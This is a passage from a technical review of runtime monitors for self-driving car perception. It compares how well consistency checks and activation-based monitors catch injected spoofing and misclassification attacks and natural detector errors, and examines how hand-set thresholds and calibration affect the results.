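The share of shared misses is probably somewhat too high. Cao and colleagues count an object as found only if its detected box and its label have an intersection over union above 0.3 when seen from above. A pedestrian's box 0.7 metres wide fails this test if it is about 0.4 metres off to one side, so some objects in the "neither" column may have two slightly misplaced boxes instead of none. Stronger detectors also leave fewer objects in that column. For Waymo Open, Cao and colleagues report the share of objects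 that only the camera detector finds (14.8% of pedestrians and 5.1% of cars, close to the nuScenes figures), but not the share that both detectors miss.

### Are the misses independent?

Some safety arguments assume that sensors fail independently. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) reasons that if each of two independent sensing systems fails with probability p, both fail together with probability p². On nuScenes, the camera detector misses 53.6% of all objects and the LiDAR detector 39.8%. If these misses were independent, both would miss

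0.536 × 0.398 = 21.3%

of the objects, but the observed share is 31.2%. Distance explains part of the gap, since far objects are hard for both sensors. Yet even within 10 metres, independence predicts 2.9% and the observed share is 5.2%.

Detectors can also share errors because they learn similar tasks in similar ways. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different designs on separate data, and their errors still had a correlation of close to 0.60, where 0 would mean no linear relation. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as different sensors would, lowered the correlation but did not remove it. The nuScenes figures give a correlation of about 0.40. The two numbers are only loosely comparable because Gottschalk and colleagues used small academic image sets, but neither justifies squaring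 p, which assumes independent errors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that software can also break this assumption by freezing or delaying data before the sensors' results are merged.

Comparing the neural detector with a method that works differently can reduce shared errors. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses a geometric algorithm that separates LiDAR points on the ground from points on anything that rises above it. The algorithm doesn't need to recognise an object, so an animal that no detector has learned to recognise can still count as an obstacle. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the neural detector has not reported, and the car could hit it, the car brakes.

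The experimenters ran the geometric algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo Open, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The algorithm found 7,402 of them, according to an automatic comparison. The experimenters inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none, because the human label was too large or out of place in 153 cases and the algorithm had split one vehicle into several parts in the other 10.

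This figure is the algorithm's recall, not a monitor's, because the test included no neural detector, and it does not account for false alarms. The same vehicles also recur from frame to frame, so the obstacles are not independent. A neural detector that missed an obstacle the algorithm found would have disagreed with it, whereas on nuScenes the camera could not provide such a disagreement for most of the LiDAR detector's misses. The algorithm still relies on the LiDAR, so it misses any obstacle that returns no laser points, just as a neural LiDAR detector would, and fog and haze reduce the LiDAR's range.

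## Do monitors do as well on natural errors as on inserted ones?

The best consistency checks reach a recall of at least 95% on inserted errors, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. When the activation-based monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues was tested on a LiDAR detector's natural misses, it had to flag half of the clean frames to catch 80% of the faulty ones. Natural errors are probably harder to catch, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the tests also used different monitors and scoring. Recall also varies among inserted errors, and for one of the consistency checks it ranges from 42% to 100% depending on what the experimenters inserted.

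### What each kind of test makes easy

An experimenter who inserts an error knows where and when it occurs, so computing recall takes no human labels. Inserting errors also lets experimenters test cases that recordings rarely contain, such as a car that vanishes from the detector's output at close range. But the experimenter chooses the form of the error, often with the monitor's method in mind. For example, someone who has built a monitor that checks motion will tend to insert objects that move implausibly.

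The detector determines which natural errors occur and how often, and some are errors that nobody would think of inserting. Natural errors also cluster on distant, half-hidden or briefly visible objects, which often give the monitor little evidence too. An inserted error can just as easily affect a large, well-lit car 15 metres ahead.

A high recall on injected errors, such as the 97% of Chen and colleagues' KITTI monitor, therefore need not carry over to natural ones.

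### Ghost objects in LiDAR data

Much of the evidence on inserted errors comes from security research, in which experimenters manipulate sensor data or images. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposes a check called 3D-TC2 for ghost objects planted in LiDAR data. It predicts from earlier frames how objects will move and compares the prediction with the detector's boxes. This can expose a planted car because it appears suddenly, without the history of motion a real car would have.

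In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) re-tested 3D-TC2 on nuScenes with two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. They also tested CARLO, which checks whether the laser beams around a detected box behave as they would around a solid object, and their own monitor, ADoPT. ADoPT moves the raw laser points from the previous ten frames to where they should be now, then searches the new frame for clusters of points that have no counterpart.

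The main test used ten scenes, or about 200 seconds of driving. Each monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of unmanipulated frames it flagged.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Recall, ghost cars | Recall, ghost cyclists | Recall, ghost pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
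| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO flags frames with a ghost hardly more often than frames without one, so it performs close to chance on this test. 3D-TC2 catches nearly all ghost cars but only about half of the ghost pedestrians. Its recall for ghost cyclists falls from 95.0% to 45.8% when the detector is SECOND instead of PointPillars.

One possible explanation is that SECOND often did not report the planted cyclist. 3D-TC2 can check only objects that have a box, so it would then have nothing to flag. There would also be no perception error to catch, but the test would still count a miss by the monitor.

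The same doubt applies to a second test, in which Cho and colleagues inserted a fainter kind of ghost car into 355 frames. ADoPT caught 85.4% of these, with a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. 3D-TC2 caught 53.5% with PointPillars and 84.2% with SECOND, and flagged about 16% of clean frames with either detector. Cho and colleagues say such manipulations succeed against detectors less than 21% of the time, but they don't state whether the 355 frames contain only successful ones.

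ADoPT has the best results in both tests, but they somewhat overstate how well it would do in practice. Cho and colleagues chose its clustering settings separately for each kind of ghost, to best balance recall against false alarms, and they report the scores at those settings. On the road, nobody would know in advance which kind of ghost to tune for. Even a false-alarm rate of 4.5% would mean 1,620 flagged frames an hour at ten frames per second.

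High recall on planted ghosts is also weak evidence that a monitor will catch the ghosts a detector produces by itself. If a detector mistakes a bush for a pedestrian, the laser points on the bush are real and were there in the previous ten frames, so nothing in them would trigger ADoPT's alarm. ADoPT never uses the detector's output, so it cannot catch errors that arise inside the detector. 3D-TC2 does use the detector's boxes, but it would probably also accept this ghost if the detector reported it consistently.

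The false-alarm rates need a similar correction, because the "clean" frames in these tests are unmanipulated but may still contain errors. If PointPillars detects an object that isn't there in one of these frames and 3D-TC2 flags it, the test counts a correct alarm as false. Cho and colleagues attribute the weakness of the older checks partly to badly fitting or false boxes. Some of 3D-TC2's false alarms may therefore be correct alarms about natural errors, but the published figures don't separate these from real false alarms.

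### Cars that the detector calls people

Manipulation can also give a real object the wrong class. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) tests PercepGuard, a monitor for this case. PercepGuard uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict an object's class from only the position, height and width of its box in successive frames. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted class differs from the detector's. A car misclassified as a person usually still has a wide box and moves like a car.

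Man and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv3 and the tracker SORT on videos from Berkeley DeepDrive and altered the appearance of cars until the detector classified them as people. The first row below covers manipulations aimed only at the detector. The other rows cover manipulations also designed to evade the monitor.

| Manipulation | Monitor recall |
|---|---|
| Aimed only at the detector | 99.6% to 100% |
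| Also evasive, small altered area | 98.7% |
| Also evasive, larger altered area | 85.7% |
| Also evasive, most of the scene altered | 42.4% |

Every row uses the same monitor and the same source of videos. Recall falls from nearly 100% to 42% because the experimenters made the errors harder to catch, so the top row alone is a poor measure of how good the monitor is.

The last row may even be too favourable. Man and colleagues define the success rate of a manipulation as the share of all targeted objects that the detector misclassifies without an alarm from the monitor. The detector misclassified 88.1% of the cars in this test, so the success rate should be

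0.881 × (1 − 0.424) = 51%

but they print 62.7%, which would correspond to a recall of about 29%.

In CARLA, detection improved when the recurrent network also received the car's own speed and the object's relative speed, and the monitor then caught 99% of evasive manipulations that affected only the camera. On real roads and in a car park, it detected 43 of 45 manipulations. The vehicles in the two missed cases were moving at 2 miles per hour, a speed at which a car moves like a person. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a manipulation that shifts boxes coherently from frame to frame, which leaves motion checks less to detect.

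On unmanipulated data, PercepGuard's false-alarm rate was 5% on Berkeley DeepDrive and 8% in CARLA. These are percentages of tracks, whereas ADoPT's 4.5% is a percentage of frames, so they aren't directly comparable. Berkeley DeepDrive's tracking videos last 40 seconds and contain about 81 labelled objects each. If 5% of those objects triggered false alarms, the monitor would raise about four per video, or one every ten seconds. When Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard's recurrent network on CARLA and tested it on the real Berkeley DeepDrive videos, the false-alarm rate rose to 17%.

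Natural class errors would probably be harder for PercepGuard to catch than the inserted ones. The inserted swap between a car and a person is one of the easiest to notice because the two differ greatly in shape and speed. The natural class flips described earlier were between a bus and a truck, a car and a van, or a cyclist and a pedestrian. A truck misclassified as a bus has a box and path similar to a real bus's, so they give the recurrent network little evidence that the class is wrong.

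Natural errors are also rarer, which lowers precision. At 99% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, PercepGuard's precision would be 95% if half of all tracks were misclassified, but 29% if only 2% were. If the monitor also caught only half of those errors, because natural confusions are subtler, precision would fall to 17%.

### Fog

*Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (Xu, Deng and Zhang) tests in Apollo and CARLA how worsening natural conditions can affect a monitor's recall on inserted errors. The monitor extends *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which checks sensor data for consistency over space and time. It picks out distinctive points, such as corners and edges, inside each detected box and predicts where they should appear in the next image. If the box disappears but the points appear where predicted, the object is evidently still there, and the monitor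 raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if the object's class changes while its points continue as before.

The experimenters inserted errors by overwriting the output of the YOLOv4 detector inside Apollo, so that an obstacle vanished or a car was labelled a "bird". They also falsified the self-driving car's position and motion data. They ran each kind of error ten times in each setting and compared their monitor with PercepGuard and with DetectorGuard, a defence against manipulations that hide an object.

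| Monitor | Success rate outside fog | Success rate in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' monitor, all errors | 99.5% | 0% |
| PercepGuard, wrong classes | 99% | 0% |
| DetectorGuard, hidden objects | 74% | 0% |

Xu and colleagues blame the fog results mainly on the limits of YOLOv4 and the difficulty of finding distinctive points in foggy images, which together led to flickering boxes and false detections. They also report false alarms on motorways, where higher speeds leave fewer stable points to follow, but give no false-alarm rate.

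The flickering boxes in fog are natural errors, and a perception monitor ought to flag them. But if a test scores only the detection of inserted errors, the flickers are a disturbance, and a monitor gets no credit for flagging them.

The results outside fog depend on errors that are unusually easy for the monitor to catch. When the experimenters delete a car's box from the output, the car is still plainly visible in the image, so the monitor has plenty of points to confirm it is there. On its own, a detector is more likely to lose a car that has become hard to see, and then the points tend to disappear too. Natural misses are probably more like the errors in the fog runs than those in the clear runs, although few road conditions are as bad as heavy fog.

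### Natural misses on nuScenes

Activation-based monitors have been tested more directly on natural errors, because training them already requires labelling each frame by whether the detector failed. Those for camera detectors mainly used signals from the last layer of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the raw data. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024), an earlier step towards TRIM, compared the backbone layers of two LiDAR detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, on KITTI and nuScenes. In its tests, signals from earlier layers improved error detection but took more computing.

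TRIM extends this idea by giving its network statistics from four successive labelled frames, which span 1.5 seconds. For each frame, it computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles at two early stages in CenterPoint's backbone, which gives 1,920 numbers.

The errors are all of the detector's natural misses in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. A frame is faulty if the detector misses at least one labelled road user in this corridor, by the 3-metre rule described earlier. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor on 560 scenes, adjusted it on another 140 and tested it on 150 more. The test scenes contained 6,019 frames, of which 918 were faulty.

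The monitor's AUROC on the test scenes was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for an otherwise identical version that used only the current frame. Its AUROC was 0.736 on the 140 scenes used for adjustment, so changing the scenes shifted the score more than adding history did. But both versions ran on the same test scenes, which makes the small gain more credible.

For a recall r and a false-alarm rate f, the precision on these frames is

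918r / (918r + 5,101f)

because 5,101 of the frames are clean. The table applies this to the published false-alarm rates.

| Monitor recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Monitor precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

Yatbaz and colleagues accordingly recommend the monitor as one source of evidence among several, not as an alarm in its own right.

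The results could be somewhat worse in use than the table suggests, because Yatbaz and colleagues used the test frames to choose the threshold that gave each recall. A carmaker would have to fix the threshold in advance. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, recall averaged 66% (standard deviation 10 percentage points) and the false-alarm rate averaged 37% (standard deviation 9 points) over three training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

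### Why low confidence is a poor warning sign

Yatbaz and colleagues also scored two simple monitors that use only CenterPoint's output, and both did worse than random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. The first monitor rates a frame as more suspicious when the detector's highest confidence score in that frame is lower, and its AUROC was 0.436. The second averages the highest confidence score over four frames, and its AUROC was 0.423.

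The likely reason, according to Yatbaz and colleagues, is that faulty frames tend to contain more objects. Suppose that a detector misses each object with a probability of 3%, independently of the others. On a quiet road with two cars, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.97² = 6%

while at a junction with 20 road users it is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%

The junction is also more likely to contain at least one object that the detector reports with very high confidence, so a monitor that uses only the highest confidence score rates the junction as the safer of the two.

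If the two monitors treated high confidence as suspicious instead of low confidence, they would score 0.564 and 0.577, so flagging busy scenes would be slightly better than guessing. Some of TRIM's 0.704 may come from the same effect, since the detector's internal signals presumably also reflect how busy a scene is. A baseline that counts the detector's boxes would help measure this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

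Logic rules and consistency checks compare the identity, position and class of objects. The confidence monitors ignore all three, so their low scores are not evidence against rules or consistency checks. Suppose a detector reports a van with a confidence of 0.95 in four successive frames, and a cyclist with a confidence of 0.80 in the first, second and fourth. The highest confidence in every frame is 0.95, so neither confidence monitor reacts to the missing cyclist. A flicker check would flag the gap because it follows each object separately.

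### Errors, monitors or scoring?

AUROC is available for only some of these monitors, so the table below compares them by balanced accuracy, calculated from the published rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean cases that the monitor doesn't flag, and guessing gives 50%. TRIM's figure uses the recall from the table above that gives the highest balanced accuracy. PercepGuard's rates are per track and the others are per frame, so small differences are not meaningful.

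| Monitor | Error | Kind of error | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Car called a person, not evasive | Injected | 97% |
| ADoPT | Ghost pedestrian | Injected | 95% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | Ghost car | Injected | 89% |
| PercepGuard | Car called a person, most of the scene altered | Injected | 69% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | Ghost pedestrian | Injected | 68% |
| TRIM | Any missed object in the corridor | Natural | 65% |
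| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | Ghost pedestrian | Injected | 64% |
| CARLO | Ghost pedestrian | Injected | 50% |

TRIM's result on natural errors is within the range of results on injected errors, but far below the best of them. 3D-TC2 has about as much difficulty catching ghost pedestrians as TRIM has catching natural misses.

The choice of error matters. With the same detector, 3D-TC2 scores about 21 percentage points lower on a ghost pedestrian than on a ghost car. The choice of monitor matters at least as much, since results for the same ghost pedestrian range from 50% to 95% across monitors.

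Scoring also affects the results, although these studies give less information about how much. Yatbaz and colleagues varied the distance within which a detection counts as matching a label from 1 to 4 metres. TRIM's AUROC rose as this distance was shortened, while its false-alarm rate at 95% recall stayed roughly the same. The rule for a faulty frame also makes the monitor's task harder. One missed pedestrian 45 metres away makes a whole frame faulty, and TRIM has to infer this from statistics that cover everything the LiDAR detects, whereas 3D-TC2 can compare individual boxes with predictions.

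No monitor in the table has had its recall measured on both injected and natural errors, so we don't know how much of the difference in recall is due to natural errors being harder to catch. The fog runs and the subtlety of natural class flips suggest that a substantial part is. I expect the consistency checks at the top of the table to have much lower recall on natural errors, and ADoPT to catch hardly any that arise inside the detector.

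### Two kinds of monitor on the same errors

A fairer comparison would run a consistency check and an activation-based monitor on the same errors. Man and colleagues did this with injected errors, comparing PercepGuard with NIC, which learns an image classifier's normal patterns of internal signals and flags images that produce other patterns. They applied two kinds of manipulation to cars: patterns optimised to mislead the detector, and ordinary pictures of other objects.

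PercepGuard outperformed NIC in every case, and NIC failed to detect the ordinary pictures. Man and colleagues explain that these pictures don't push the network's internal signals outside their normal range. Like these pictures, natural errors don't come from optimised patterns, so monitors that only look for unusual signals may also miss them. This concern applies less to TRIM, which learns from labelled examples of the detector's actual misses.

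The comparison was also unequal because NIC works only with image classifiers, while the manipulations targeted an object detector. To use NIC, Man and colleagues cut each object out of the video frames and trained two classifiers on the cut-outs. NIC also checks one image at a time, so they had to combine its results over each sequence afterwards. They acknowledge that NIC would need considerable redesign before it could monitor an object detector.

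The same experiment with natural errors would be straightforward on nuScenes. The flicker check could run on CenterPoint's output for the 150 test scenes, including the unlabelled frames between the labelled ones, and TRIM's labels would show which faulty frames each monitor caught. Earlier results allow a rough estimate. If the flicker check caught a third of the 918 faulty frames, in line with the overlap between the two checks of Ramanagopal and colleagues, and 87% of its alarms were correct, as for the KITTI monitor, it would raise 306 correct alarms and about 46 false ones. Its false-alarm rate would be 0.9%, compared with 23.9% for TRIM at a recall of 50%.

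Both assumptions come from other detectors and other data, and they may be too optimistic for nuScenes. If they are even roughly right, the flicker check would be much better than TRIM at flagging objects that the detector loses and finds again. It would still raise no alarm for a pedestrian the detector never boxes, and only TRIM would give a signal in that case, though a weak one.

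## How much do the results depend on hand-written thresholds?

Nearly every rule and consistency check contains hand-written thresholds, such as how short a gap must be to count as a flicker. Most of the researchers who chose these thresholds tested only one setting, so the effect on recall and false alarms is largely unmeasured, although arithmetic on the published rules shows that it can be large.

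### The constants and who varied them

| Study | Constants set by hand | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues (PerceMon, 2021) | Confidence above 0.8 now and 0.7 one frame earlier; box overlap of 30%; four image margins without printed values | One |
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | 54 image rectangles; matching radius of zero | One |
| Antonante and colleagues (2022) | Position tolerance of 2.5 m; region within 5 m of a lane | One |
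| Kang and colleagues (2020) | Time window T for flicker and appear, without a printed value for the street video | One |
| Yatbaz and colleagues (TRIM, 2026) | Detection score of 0.1; matching distance of 3 m; corridor 50 m long; four frames of history | Matching distances from 1 to 4 m; one to eight frames of history |

PerceMon's margins determine which objects the consistency rule covers. In an image 1,242 pixels wide, like KITTI's, margins of 100 pixels on the left and right would leave 84% of the width under the rule, while 300-pixel margins would leave 52%. Pedestrians often step into the road from the sides of the image, so the choice of margin could matter a great deal.

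Chen and colleagues write that the precision of their dictionary of normal boxes depends strongly on the size of the rectangles. They consider 54 a good balance between speed and detection, but report no results for any other grid. Antonante and colleagues found that one parameter used to train their factor graph made little difference, but they did not vary the 2.5 m tolerance.

Kang and colleagues let the user choose a time window of T seconds, within which an object may appear or disappear at most once. They suggest 1 second for television footage and 30 seconds for software that distinguishes walking from cycling. A 1-second window would be risky on the road because it could flag correct detections. The motorcycle that two rounds of annotators overlooked was in view for less than a second, so a detector that correctly found it would trigger the appear check.

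TRIM varies the most settings. The AUROC of its three-layer version stayed between 0.692 and 0.697 with two to eight frames of history, compared with 0.679 for a single frame, so the exact length hardly matters within that range. TRIM also describes the effect of the matching distance, but gives no figures for it.

### Confidence limits on the KITTI cyclist

The six KITTI frames in which SqueezeDet turns a cyclist into a pedestrian show how sensitive a rule can be. The strict rule applies once a cyclist's confidence exceeds 0.7 (the trigger), and then requires the same class with confidence above 0.6 (the floor). Applying other constants to the same published confidences gives these results:

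| Trigger | Floor | Wrong classes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 2 of 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | Any | 0 of 2 | 0 |

Lowering the floor by 0.05 removes both false alarms. Raising the trigger to 0.8 disables the rule, because the cyclist's confidence never exceeds 0.75. Six frames are too few to show which setting is best in general, but 0.8 is a plausible choice, since PerceMon's own test used it. Mallick and colleagues used the same tool on dashcam videos with limits of 0.3 and 0.25. Detectors also differ in how they assign confidence, so a carmaker that replaces its detector would have to recheck the limits.

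### Overlap and frame rate

PerceMon's second rule is meant to require that an object's box overlap its previous box by at least 30%. (The printed formula does not express this, so suppose someone has corrected it.) Seen from above, a car of length L that approaches at speed v, in data with f frames per second, has an overlap of

1 − v/(fL)

or zero if that number is negative. A 4.5 m car closing at 30 m/s moves 3 m between frames at 10 Hz, so its new box overlaps the old one by 33%, just enough to pass. At 2 Hz it moves 15 m and the boxes do not overlap at all, so a perfectly correct track raises an alarm.

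The car breaks the rule whenever v exceeds 0.7fL. At 10 Hz the limit is 31.5 m/s, which two cars approaching each other at 60 km/h each would exceed. At 2 Hz it is 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. The limit is lower for smaller objects. For a pedestrian whose box is 0.7 m long, it is about 18 km/h at 10 Hz, so someone standing still in front of a car doing 30 km/h would set off an alarm.

These figures assume that the software measures positions relative to the moving car. On a fixed map the pedestrian would not move at all. In a camera image, where PerceMon actually compares boxes, an approaching car mainly grows. If it is directly ahead, the old box covers a share of the new one equal to

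(new distance / old distance)²

At the same closing speed of 30 m/s, this share falls below 30% only when the car starts less than 6.6 m away if the frame rate is 10 Hz, but less than 33 m away if it is 2 Hz. The meaning of a 30% limit therefore depends on the frame rate and the coordinates.

A better check would compare the new box with a prediction of where the object should be now. Antonante and colleagues do this in their temporal tests by first moving each obstacle according to its estimated speed. When no estimate is available, they use an average speed for the obstacle's class and adjust the 2.5 m tolerance for the added uncertainty.

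### Thresholds in the scoring

The scoring has thresholds too. TRIM's 3 m rule, for example, accepts any detection of the right class with a score above 0.1. If the detector puts a pedestrian box with a score of 0.12 about 2.9 m to one side of a real pedestrian, the pedestrian counts as found, and an alarm counts as false if nothing else is wrong in the frame. But a planner that ignores boxes scoring below 0.3 would not receive that detection. Raising the scoring threshold to 0.3 would probably relabel some clean frames as faulty, which would raise the monitor's precision if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

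In the Apollo experiment, Antonante and colleagues used 2.5 m as both the largest acceptable difference between two sensors and the largest acceptable error against the simulator's ground truth. These thresholds should differ, because two outputs that are each within 2.5 m of the truth can be up to 5 m apart. If the camera detector places a car 2 m too far left and the LiDAR detector places it 2 m too far right, both errors are acceptable, but the outputs are 4 m apart and the test raises a false alarm. The test can also miss errors. If the camera detector is 3 m off and the LiDAR detector is 1 m off in the same direction, the camera's error is too large, but the outputs are only 2 m apart and the test passes. Preventing all such false alarms would require a tolerance of 5 m between sensors, which would make missed errors more common.

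### Distributions learned from labels

The designers of Fixy, Kang and colleagues, replaced limits on size and speed with distributions learned from existing labels. Their default method is a kernel density estimate. Given n labelled cars with volumes v₁ to vₙ, it estimates how common a volume v is as

p(v) = (1/nh) · Σ K((v − vᵢ)/h)

where K is a smooth bump, such as a bell curve, and h is its width. Each labelled car adds a bump at its own volume, so p(v) is high where many cars lie and low where there are few. Nobody has to decide at what volume a car becomes implausible. On Lyft Level 5, Fixy's top candidates for label omissions were correct far more often than those of the hand-written check.

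Fixy still relies on some constants and manual choices. Users choose which features to measure, and Fixy's designers left h at the software's default without studying other values. They also discard tracks of two or fewer observations. Their example code links two boxes into a track if their intersection over union exceeds 0.5. A 4.5 m car meets this threshold only if it moves less than 1.5 m between frames, which is 27 km/h at Lyft's rate of roughly five labelled frames per second. With this setting, the code would leave a faster car's boxes unlinked, and the short-track filter would then discard them.

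Fixy's score also treats features as independent. If a detector draws too small a box around a van in ten successive frames, the ten implausible volumes are largely the same evidence repeated.

### Constants mined from recordings

Mining means searching trusted recordings for the tightest threshold that all of them satisfy. In the KITTI clip, the lowest confidence in a frame that classifies the cyclist correctly is 0.57. A mined minimum of 0.57 would catch both misclassifications without a false alarm, but this is hardly a test, because the threshold comes from the same six frames.

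The dictionary of Chen and colleagues is a driving example, because its size limits are the smallest and largest sizes found in the labels. Most of its size alarms on real detections were correct. The limits allow no tolerance beyond the labels, so the number of false alarms depends on how many labels each rectangle contains. If a new, correct box comes from the same source as n independent labels, the chance that it is smaller or larger than all of them is

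2/(n + 1)

which is 2% for 99 labels. Dividing the image into four times as many rectangles would leave about 25 labels in each, on average, and raise the chance to about 8%. Fewer rectangles would have the opposite drawback, because the ranges would widen and a traffic light labelled as a van would be more likely to pass.

The problem is worse for video than the formula indicates, because a van that stays in one rectangle for 50 frames contributes 50 labels that contain little more information than a single label would.

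### Thresholds calibrated to an error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the largest value in the recordings with one of a chosen rank. Suppose an engineer has n error-free drives and records the monitor's highest suspicion score in each. For a chosen error rate α, the alarm threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 drives and α = 10%, k is 90. A new error-free drive then exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 10%. The guarantee limits false alarms per drive and implies nothing about recall, for which the engineer would need recordings with labelled errors.

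The guarantee from calibration holds only if the new drive is exchangeable with the calibration drives, meaning that the order in which they occurred carries no information. A first drive in snow after 99 in sunshine is not exchangeable with them. The bound on missed alarms in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes a term for the distance between the calibration data and the data in use, but nobody knows this distance for a city where the car has not yet driven.

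*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies the method to a self-driving car in CARLA. Strictly, each test drive needs a fresh calibration set, but the researchers reuse one set for all of them and justify this by its size.

The clearest driving result on shifted data concerns a detector's own confidence threshold, not a monitor's. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated the camera detector YOLOv8x to miss at most 20% of objects per image on average. They chose the highest confidence threshold τ for which

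n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in n calibration images. With 128 images, half of the 256 foggy ones in the DAWN dataset of bad-weather photographs, R(τ) may be at most 19.4%, which leaves a small margin for chance.

| Calibration images | Test images | Objects missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, all weather together | DAWN, fog | 25.1% | Not given |
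| DAWN, each weather separately | Same weather | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| Berkeley DeepDrive, clear days | Berkeley DeepDrive, night | 28% to 36% | Not given |
| Berkeley DeepDrive, each night condition separately | Same condition | Within 20% | 43 to 117 |

A threshold calibrated on clear days missed up to 36% of objects at night, nearly twice the limit. Calibrating separately for each condition brought misses back within the limit but produced dozens of false detections in every image. It also requires the car to know the current weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not identify fog. No threshold can recover the 11% to 18% of objects that YOLOv8x did not report even at a confidence of 0.001. A monitor calibrated on clear days could likewise exceed its intended error rate when conditions change.

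Calibration also leaves someone to choose α. Taylor and colleagues propose choosing a price instead: λ, the number of false detections worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box is real with probability p, keeping it costs 1 − p false detections on average, and dropping it costs λp. The cheaper choice is to keep it when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

so at λ = 10 the cut-off is 9.1%. This is easier to defend than a bare 0.8, because people can argue about the price of a miss. The probabilities still have to be right, though. In DAWN's foggy images, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the software would discard some boxes that were worth keeping.

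### Embedding Temporal Logic

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, dispense with boxes, classes and confidence scores. A pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The user supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor treats the situation as present when

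min d(z, g) ≤ ε

where z is the current image's embedding, g ranges over the embeddings of the reference images, and d is a distance. Temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually" then combine these conditions into rules.

The monitor still depends on the threshold ε, which can matter as much as a confidence limit. In one example, the references show an object that a robot has not yet grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance from the references rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor correctly detects the grasp in the last frame, where the distance first exceeds ε, but it would not do so if ε were 5% larger.

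Kapoor and colleagues calibrated ε in two ways. One maximises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the frames in which the monitor correctly recognises the situation, FP those in which it wrongly reports it, and FN those in which it misses it. The other threshold is conformal, with α = 10%. Each calibration run gives the largest distance at which the situation was really present, and the threshold is the k-th smallest of these distances, where k is 37 for 40 runs. In at least 90% of new, exchangeable runs, the monitor should then recognise the situation in every frame where it occurs.

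None of the data come from a driving dataset. The closest test uses a simulated car that moves at constant speed on a plane and can only steer, with 40 runs for calibration and 60 for testing. The other tests use simulated and real robot arms. Precision and recall below refer to recognising a situation, not to catching a detector's errors.

| Situation | Precision, F1 threshold | Recall, F1 threshold | Precision, conformal | Recall, conformal |
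|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car at its goal | 87% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Simulated car near an obstacle | 69% | 94% | 70% | 92% |
| Simulated arm has grasped the object | 97% | 99.9% | 98% | 88% |
| Simulated arm has placed the object | 90% | 100% | 93% | 92% |

The conformal threshold raised recall only for the car at its goal, although Kapoor and colleagues present it as the cautious choice that favours recall. In the other three cases, the F1 threshold was already lenient and the conformal one was stricter. On real robot recordings, the monitor detected every frame in which the arm had released an object, but only 16% of its detections were correct. An open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release, so the embeddings overlap and no choice of ε can separate the two situations.

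The choice of threshold also affects the comparison with other methods. Across three simulated robot-arm tasks, the monitor's average F1 score was 0.817 with the F1 threshold and 0.789 with the conformal threshold. The best competing method scored 0.790.

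## Do monitors run fast enough and warn early enough?

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the car can still react. The monitor takes time to compute a verdict, and some rules also need later frames to reach one. Both delays reduce the time left to brake. Most of the monitors that researchers have timed take a few milliseconds or less per frame, while frames at 10 Hz are 100 milliseconds apart. Waiting for later frames can take hundreds of times longer than the computation. There is very little data on how soon the alarm comes after an error starts.

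### Computation time

| Study | Computation time | Work included | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues (PerceMon) | 0.007 ms with 2 objects, 0.54 to 0.63 ms with 10 | One rule, one new frame | Not stated |
| Yatbaz and colleagues (TRIM) | 0.159 ms | Temporal network only | CPU, model not stated |
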